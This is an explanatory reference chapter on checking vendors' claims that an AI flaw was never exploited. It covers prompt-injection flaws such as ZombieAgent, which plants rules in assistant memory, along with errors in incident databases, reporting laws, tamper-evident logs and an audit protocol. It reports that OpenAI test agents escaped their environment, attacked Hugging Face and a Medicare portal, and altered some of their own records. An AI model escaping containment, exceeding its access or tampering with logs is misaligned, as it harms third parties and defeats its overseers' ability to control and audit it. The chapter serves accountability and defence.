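The OECD monitor has an entry on the same gap, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). Its machine-written explanation refers to "a security risk that could cause harm", which is close to what Korman had established.

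### The ZombieAgent entry

The monitor did worse with a flaw in ChatGPT. On 8 January 2026, Radware (2026) announced that its researchers had found ZombieAgent, a successor to their ShadowLeak attack. Both attacks could steal data through hidden instructions, but ZombieAgent could also spread to the user's contacts and plant rules in the assistant's long-term memory to keep collecting data each time the user came back.

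The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* states that OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025, "but incidents of data theft had already occurred." The explanation below it says "The harm is realized, not just potential" and classes the case as an incident. Both passages are labelled "AI generated".

Radware's announcement does not support this. It describes what attackers could do, but gives no victim, date of a theft or stolen data. In the one sentence that mentions real attackers, Pascal Geenens, Radware's vice president for threat intelligence, said that companies cannot see how AI agents treat untrusted content, and that this creates "a dangerous blind spot that attackers are already exploiting." But Geenens was talking about AI agents in general. The legal notice at the end of the announcement also gives this sentence as its example of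 a "forward-looking statement", a category for plans, beliefs and predictions rather than historical facts.

Radware sells security products, so it would have had a strong commercial reason to publicise a real theft through ZombieAgent if it had known of one. The text of the OECD entry names no victim either. The two sources show that Radware found a way to steal data and told OpenAI about it, but not whether anyone stole data from a real user. The OECD defines a flaw that could plausibly lead to harm as a hazard, so it should have labelled ZombieAgent a hazard.

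It is not clear how the mistake happened, but the monitor's method makes such mistakes easy. News stories about a demonstration often describe data leaving an account without repeating that the account belonged to the researchers. Other phrases are ambiguous. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a later flaw, found by Varonis, that "allowed attackers" to extract data, which could mean either that attackers were able to do it or that they did it.

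To check for errors, the monitor has a model label each article about an event separately, then gives the event the most common label. This works if the articles are independent. If three outlets carelessly rewrite the same press release, the three matching labels come from only one source.

Corrections may also come too late. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days and writes the summary when it creates the entry. It would probably treat a correction published a week later as a separate event and leave the original summary unchanged.

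### How errors distort the counts

A single wrong entry matters little if people read it critically, but more if someone downloads thousands of entries and counts them. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. They found that the monitor's filters also let in accounts of potential vulnerabilities and general stories about a trend.

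Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers announce 100 AI flaws in a year. Attackers have exploited five of them, but only two of those cases are public. A monitor correctly labels the two public cases as incidents, but also wrongly labels a tenth of the other 98 as incidents. It will report about 12 exploited flaws, with evidence for only two. If researchers announce 200 flaws the next year and attackers again exploit five, with two cases public, the monitor will report about 22. The count nearly doubles because researchers announced more flaws.

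The same monitor has missed most of the real exploitation. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and find that it fits its rules. If half the cases that reach each filter pass it, fewer than 2 in 100 reach the database (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). A silent theft of emails would often fail at the first filter because nobody would detect it.

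Mengesha and colleagues conclude that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That may be right for car crashes or fraud, but it does not hold for the exploitation of a particular flaw, where the true number may be zero and the ZombieAgent entry would still give a lower bound of one.

In their own case study, they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 were about individual people. Three reported safety tests, and three were general accounts. Cases rose sixfold if all 12 are counted, or threefold if only the six about individuals are. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations,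 since one entry can stand for a single case or for thousands.

Researchers sometimes pool databases, which carries one database's errors into the combined figures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries, of which 7,027 (72 percent) came from the OECD monitor. It represented each entry by the first news article that the database had linked. The study examined how organisations respond to incidents and did not try to count exploited flaws. Anyone who used the same data to count exploited flaws would depend heavily on the monitor's labels. The OECD's own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, more cautiously presents its results as trends in media coverage.

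*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) avoids the worst of these problems by recording separately how a case became public and whether it hurt anyone. It covers 487 cases involving AI agents and similar systems, and marks harm as real only if a real party suffered a consequence.

| How the case became public | Cases | Cases with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
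| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues list EchoLeak as a demonstration in their catalogue because nobody has documented harm to a customer, even though the academic paper they cite for the case calls it a "real-world" exploit in its title. Only 184 of the catalogue's 487 cases have documented harm, so counting all of them as harmful incidents would overstate that number by a factor of more than two and a half.

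The figure of 2 in 199 does not establish that attackers exploit only about 1 percent of disclosed flaws. A flaw goes into the "no real harm" group when no source documents any harm, whether the vendor searched thoroughly, searched badly or never looked. The catalogue may also record a later attack as a separate entry and leave the original disclosure's label unchanged. Kumar and colleagues say that their data cannot be used to estimate failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, and that the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels, so the review was not an independent test of those labels.

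### FLARE-AI

Better reports from the people who find flaws would help all of these databases. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CISA and the five databases above. The reporting forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's form at Bugcrowd to 53 on the ATLAS form. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only Google and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates flaw reports, asked whether the flaw was already public, which affects how soon attackers might start using it.

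The comparison covers about 30 kinds of information, but none concerns a search of old records for earlier attacks. One category, "adversary tactics", covers techniques that an attacker "used or could use", so a form could include it without distinguishing real attacks from possible ones.

Longpre and colleagues then built their own system, FLARE-AI, which lets someone write one report and send it to several companies and databases. It begins with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four types the report is assigned: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. Only six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read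 and convert into their own formats.

The optional field for session identifiers could be very useful for checking a no-exploitation claim. The identifiers let the vendor find the reporter's own tests in its logs. Those tests could then serve as a positive control when the vendor searches for earlier attacks.

The question about harm is less useful because the finder of a flaw usually can't know the answer. Someone who discovers a way to steal emails will probably choose "no", meaning "not that I know of". A database may then record that answer as a finding that no harm occurred. CISA's "none" for EchoLeak has a similar weakness because that scheme also lacks an "unknown" option. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI asked for an "unknown" option on questions that need specialist knowledge, such as which AI system is affected. The option would make just as much sense for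 the question about harm.

Longpre and colleagues publish a sample report that blurs the distinction between a researcher's test and a real-world incident. It describes someone extracting part of the internal structure of OpenAI's models through ordinary queries. The report lists the detection method as "testing" and the reporter as an independent observer, yet marks the case as a real-world incident with real-world harm. One could defend this, because the extraction obtained real company secrets. But software that counted the "real-world harm" field would add a researcher's test to the total of harmful incidents.

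No figures yet show whether FLARE-AI improves reporting. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and some of the security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found. The sessions led to changes in the form, but the paper gives no completion times or error rates. It leaves to future research whether the form affects the number of reports and how quickly companies deal with them.

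Citing earlier work, Longpre and colleagues also write that AI models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. An intruder who takes over an ordinary server usually changes something, such as adding a program or an account, and an investigator can look for that change. But a prompt injection normally leaves the model unchanged, so nobody can tell by examining it afterwards whether it once followed an attacker's instructions.

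This is true of the model but not of the software around it, which may have logged the attack. ZombieAgent is a different kind of partial exception because it plants rules in the assistant's memory. The account remains in an exploited state until someone deletes those rules, and OpenAI could search saved memories for them.

### What companies must report by law

AI incident databases depend on what people choose to make public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies can collect far more complete information about incidents in their own systems, and that reporting laws could give outsiders access to some of it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York had laws specifically on reporting AI incidents in May 2026.

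| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
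| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The same as Article 55, for companies that sign the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same as Article 55 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches or loss of control involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, but the state will produce anonymised yearly summaries |
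| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar events involving a frontier model | 72 hours | State authorities | No |

None of these rules requires a company to report a flaw merely because someone could have exploited it. The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company that finds a flaw has no serious incident to report if it searches its logs and sees no attack, or if it has no logs to search.

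AI reporting laws might not require anyone to report even a confirmed theft. Suppose attackers had used EchoLeak to copy one company's emails. Copilot was probably not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply, even once the EU's postponed rules for such systems take effect. If a model with systemic risk was involved, the theft might be a serious incident under Article 55, because lawyers could argue that it broke laws protecting privacy. The only breaches the two US laws cover are those of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the theft of a customer's emails would not qualify as one. The GDPR would be much more likely to require a report, because it covers personal data whatever kind of software leaked it.

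The code of practice adds detail to Article 55, but its purpose is to manage very large risks. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists the four areas it singles out:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control over AI

A company that reports an incident under the code has to explain what happened. The third draft, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes it, asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", along with an analysis of the root cause and the outputs that contributed. That information would be very useful for investigating a prompt injection, but a company whose logs were too poor to reconstruct the events could submit a much less detailed report.

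None of the five rules requires a company that denies exploitation to support the denial with evidence. SB 53 comes closest, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models. The law limits that term to disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would not normally cover a false statement that nobody had used a flaw to read customers' emails, though other laws against misleading customers or investors might.

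Mengesha and colleagues note that Article 72 of the EU's AI Act and the EU's code of practice both require some companies to collect and analyse data about their systems in use, but that neither specifies how to analyse it. A company could therefore probably comply by monitoring new conversations, without searching old ones for attacks on a flaw it had just learned about.

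## What access would let an outsider check the claim?

AI reporting laws give customers and researchers no way to check a vendor's denial, so these outsiders depend on what the vendor agrees to show them or a court orders it to hand over. Suppose the vendor of Dana's assistant announces that it searched its records and found no exploitation. Dana's employer, a university researcher, a security firm or a government inspector might want to check this. There are six main forms of access, listed here from weakest to strongest.

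| Form of access | What it can establish | What the vendor can still withhold | Cost to users' privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement of method | What the vendor says it searched, and who answers for the statement | Every record | Almost none |
| Log exports to customers | Whether the exported records show an attack on that customer | Fields it leaves out, and other customers' records | Employers see more of what their staff do |
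| Report by a hired forensic firm | That specialists examined certain records, and what they concluded | Systems outside the contract, and often the full report | The firm's staff read some private messages |
| Queries that return only counts | How many records exist for each day, and how many match a description | The records behind the numbers | Low, if the system refuses to count very small groups |
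| Supervised reading on site | Whether particular records support the vendor's conclusion | Records it does not offer, and passages it removes from the published findings | Outsiders read private messages |
| Order from a court or regulator | Whatever the ordered records contain | Records it has already deleted, or persuades the court to exclude | Potentially high, and users have little say |

A stronger form of access does not always include the weaker ones. For example, a court could obtain millions of conversations and still not know how the vendor had searched them.

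### Statements, exports and hired investigators

A signed statement of method would contain the kind of detail that GitHub published in March 2026, such as which records the company searched and how it told attacks from tests. A named executive would sign it and have to answer for a false statement. Outsiders could check the reasoning but not the facts. If the search software had skipped one region's conversations without anyone noticing, an honest executive would still sign. Still, a vendor that has done a search can write such a statement in a few days, so it has little excuse for not providing one.

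Log exports let customers search for attacks themselves, as the US State Department did when it caught the 2023 theft of its email. This protects other customers only if enough customers search. Suppose an attacker steals data from one customer at random, 5 percent of customers search their exports, and each search finds 70 percent of attacks. The chance that anyone notices the theft is 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5 percent. The vendor also chooses which fields the logs include. Copilot's audit records omit the text of responses, so a customer could not use them to look for a suspicious image address.

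A forensic firm can examine many customers' records at once and question the vendor's engineers, but the vendor pays the firm and writes the contract. The firm may have investigated only whether anyone sent the emails in the researcher's report, which is much easier to determine than whether anyone used the flaw. A reader who sees only the conclusion may not know which question the firm investigated. A vendor that hires the firm through its lawyers may also argue that the full report is privileged. Microsoft claimed privilege when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about its deliberations over an inaccurate post. It helps to know who chose the dates and systems to examine, and whether the firm could publish without the vendor's approval.

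### Asking for numbers only

Under a counting system, the outsider writes a question, the vendor's computers apply it to every stored conversation, and the outsider receives a count. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers worked roughly this way.

The best first question for an outsider to ask is how many conversations the vendor holds from each day of the exposure window. If the vendor holds four million a day from 12 May onwards and none from before that, the outsider learns, without reading anyone's messages, that no search could have covered January to April.

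Counting attacks is harder. The outsider might ask how many responses contained an image with a very long web address on an outside site, and the vendor might answer 31,000. Most of these would probably come from marketing emails, but the outsider cannot open them to check. The outsider also cannot tell whether the vendor ran the query on all its records.

Planted conversations would help with the second problem. An outsider could open ordinary accounts under other names, hold 200 harmless conversations on random days that each contain the same unusual phrase, and later ask how many conversations contain it. An answer of 140 would mean that about 30 percent were missing from the records or missed by the query. The outsider would have to do this routinely, because nobody knows which months a future investigation will cover.

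A series of counts can also expose one person. If 12 conversations at the building firm mention a medical condition, and 11 do when the query leaves out Dana, then Dana mentioned it. Minimum group sizes and random noise prevent this, but they also hide a single theft. A vendor could solve this by giving exact counts to a few vetted investigators.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers read its internal records, and the researchers published the terms of their access. The incident is therefore an example of outside access, even though it didn't involve an outsider exploiting a flaw in a product.

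Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Related activity went back to May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

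The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. They excluded how far the intrusion had gone and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. An outsider checking a no-exploitation claim mainly needs to assess the internal investigation, which the second exclusion would prevent.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, records of each agent's actions and reasoning. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set left out anything that search had missed. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler rule. Together, the two overlapping sets contained roughly 1,300 transcripts.

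The investigators then tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. OpenAI had given them a separate record of messages that the agents had sent one another. They picked 100 of these messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had missing parts, so the set contained a little over 90 percent of the activity. Someone investigating an email assistant could use the same method by checking random entries from a mail server's log against the assistant's records. The investigators also found that the agents had altered some of the records.

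The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. According to a statement at the top of the report, it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

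METR had asked for outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators got less access than this, receiving most of the transcripts and speaking in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the report's team was too small and the dates and questions too narrow. They also objected to using a model from the incident to analyse it. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decide not to invite the investigators back. This critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as US transport accident investigators, by law if necessary. Another reader pointed out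 that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first access proved insufficient.

Wijk and colleagues had answered part of this in their report. They wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. They also wrote that they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI.

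The critics are right to question the investigators' independence, since investigators who hope to be invited back are under some pressure whatever their contract allows. But the team published its terms in enough detail for readers to see which conclusions they can rely on. A vendor inviting outsiders to check a no-exploitation claim could reduce the problem by agreeing with them beforehand on what it may remove, such as personal data. It could also guarantee that they can always publish whether they agree with the claim.

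### What OpenAI found later

OpenAI took about a week to find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It found the evidence on 20 July.

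OpenAI then began a wider review of its agents' activity and was still finding cases in September. On 26 September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, including both failed and successful attempts. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked."

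In one of the cases, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached both public and non-public files, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian and TechCrunch reports, dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public inbox. The outside investigators could not have found it, because it happened eight days before the period they covered.

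Forlini reported that by 16 October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on its disclosure page, the earliest from January. Outsiders had uncovered another episode without access to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers succeeded because the agents had written to a site that OpenAI did not control.

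### The New York Times v. OpenAI

Officials can ask a company for records without having the power to demand them. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 to ask about the July incidents and request logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had answered without releasing the logs. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) also sent OpenAI questions and called for mandatory independent audits. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, which is a legally binding demand for evidence (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

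The best-documented attempt to compel an AI company to produce its users' conversations came in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which The New York Times and other news organisations sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

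The publishers also wanted to read some of the conversations. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of them, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026), and it resisted the publishers' request in July 2025. In November Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that, in her view, OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, since those details would be removed and a court order protected the data.

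OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had to produce the whole sample (National Law Review, 2026).

A vendor that says "We searched and found nothing" is asking outsiders to accept its selection of the evidence. An outsider who also receives the conversations the vendor's search did not flag can look for attacks it missed.

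MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein found Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the records. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI still calls the demand an invasion of its users' privacy but says it has complied with the order. The users whose conversations were in the sample had not agreed to let either side read them.

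The sample would be much less useful for finding a theft than for measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would have a 99.9 percent chance of missing a single exploited conversation. Removing identifying details could also destroy evidence, because an attacker's email address looks like any other personal detail. Anyone seeking a court-ordered security search would need to ask for every record that matched certain signs of an attack, plus a random sample of the rest.

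A court also cannot recover what a company has deleted. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and put off a decision on the plaintiffs' request to penalise the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions again, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These allegations come from one side of a lawsuit, but they illustrate a difficulty for any outsider, who cannot ask a vendor to use search tools without knowing they exist.

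Compelling access through a court is also slow. About six months passed between the July 2025 request and Stein's ruling, and the publishers already had a lawsuit under way. Dana's employer has no sign of a theft, so it might not have grounds to sue.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Any form of access is less useful if the vendor can change its records before the outsider sees them. A tamper-evident log reveals such changes by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

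Suppose Dana's assistant makes four log records one morning. The hashes below are invented, and they are shortened because real hashes are often 64 characters long.

| Record | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02, opened an email about the lease | 4f1c |
| 2 | 10:14:05, sent Dana an answer | a90b |
| 3 | 10:14:06, opened a page on an unfamiliar website | 27de |
| 4 | 10:31:40, opened Dana's calendar | c358 |

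The vendor then combines the hashes in pairs:

1. It joins the hashes of records 1 and 2 (4f1c and a90b) and hashes the result, which gives 8e02.
2. It does the same with records 3 and 4 (27de and c358), which gives 51b7.
3. It joins 8e02 and 51b7 and hashes the result, which gives d66a. This final code is called the root.
4. It publishes d66a somewhere it cannot later change, such as a newspaper, or sends it to a regulator and several customers.

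Months later, an outsider asks for proof that record 3 is genuine. The vendor hands over the record and two hashes, c358 and 8e02. The outsider hashes the record to get 27de, hashes that together with c358 to get 51b7, then hashes 8e02 together with 51b7 to get d66a. This matches the published root, so record 3 was in the log when the vendor published the root and has not changed since. If the vendor had replaced the website's name with a harmless one, the outsider would have computed a different root.

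The outsider never sees the other three records. The method also works for large logs, because each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion records, the vendor would hand over about 30 hashes. The vendor should add a random number to each record before hashing it, or someone could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against its hash.

An outsider who receives all four records can recalculate the root and confirm that the vendor has not left one out. This is the more important check for a no-exploitation claim, because a vendor hiding an attack would be more likely to remove a record than to rewrite it. The vendor can also delete old records on schedule and keep their hashes, which would show the outsider that records existed for March but not what they contained.

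The vendor has to publish roots often, perhaps every hour, because it can change a record undetected until it publishes a root that covers that record. A root that it first calculates after hearing about a flaw proves nothing about what happened to the records before then.

None of this proves that the vendor recorded every event. If the assistant opens the unfamiliar website but its software never creates record 3, the vendor will build a valid root from the remaining records, and every later check will succeed. Copilot's audit log had this kind of gap, so a tamper-evident version would have preserved an incomplete list. A record can also be wrong from the start, for example if a bug makes the software log the wrong address.

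To find records missing from the assistant's log, an outsider needs a second source that the same fault would not affect, such as a mail server's log. If the server's log shows that the assistant opened an email at 10:20 and the assistant's log has no such entry, the assistant's log is incomplete.

### A protocol for an EchoLeak-type claim

The following protocol is original to this reference, and all its figures are invented. It applies to a flaw like EchoLeak, in which an attacker's email makes an assistant put private data into an image URL. Suppose the flaw became usable on day 1, a researcher reported it on day 80, and the vendor fixed it on day 200. The vendor normally deletes conversations after 30 days, and customers with zero data retention account for 20 percent of its traffic.

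1. **Freeze the records.** On the day the report arrives, the vendor stops deleting the assistant's responses, the lists of emails it retrieved, and the text of any that came from outside the customer's organisation. It gives the outsider a root calculated from these records, and a new one each day until the fix. The frozen records cover the last 150 of the 200 days. If the vendor had waited for the fix, they would have covered only the last 30. Since the frozen copy contains private mail, the vendor stores it separately, limits who can open it, and announces a date for deleting it.

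2. **Agree the definition.** Before anyone searches, the vendor and the outsider write down what counts. An attempt is an outside email with hidden instructions that the assistant retrieved. A success is a response that puts the customer's data into an outside address. Harm means that the data reached the attacker, which may require the customer's own web logs, because the employee's browser loads the image. They also agree which variants of the attack to include, how to recognise the researcher's tests, and what the vendor may remove from the outsider's report.

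3. **Run positive controls.** The search must find the researcher's own tests. The outsider also writes 40 new versions of the attack and hides them in a copy of the records, without telling the vendor's reviewers how many there are. The software and reviewers together find 34, or 85 percent. With only 40 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 94 percent.

4. **Search.** The vendor searches all the frozen records and keeps a list of everything the software flags, with the reviewers' reason for dismissing each item. It flags 6,000 conversations. The reviewers identify some as the researcher's tests and dismiss the rest as harmless. If they had found a real success, the vendor would have told that customer immediately and dropped the claim.

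5. **Have the outsider repeat a sample.** Once the vendor has handed over its results, the outsider picks 10 of the 150 days at random and runs the search again on the original records. If the vendor's search had skipped a quarter of the days, this would reveal it about 95 percent of the time, though it would catch a single skipped day only 7 percent of the time. The outsider also reads the flagged conversations under supervision. A random 300 with no errors would still leave room for about 60 wrongly dismissed attacks among the 6,000, by the rule of three, so it is worth spending the 100 hours needed to read them all. Finally, volunteer customers supply the times of 100 requests from their own computers, and the outsider finds 97 of them in the frozen records.

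6. **Publish the coverage and limits.** The vendor and the outsider each publish their findings, including the detection probability for a single exploitation:

*d* = 150/200 × 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.85 ≈ 0.49

The 0.80 is the share of traffic without zero data retention, and the 0.97 is the share of the volunteers' requests that appeared in the records. If the vendor had frozen its records only on the day of the fix, *d* would have been about 0.10. The chance of missing all of ten independent exploitations would then have been about 35 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under the protocol.

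The vendor could then honestly announce: "We found no successful use of this flaw except in the researcher's tests. Our records cover about 78 percent of traffic on 150 of the 200 days when the flaw was usable. If a single theft had occurred, we would have had roughly an even chance of finding it. Customers with zero data retention should check their own mailboxes and web logs."
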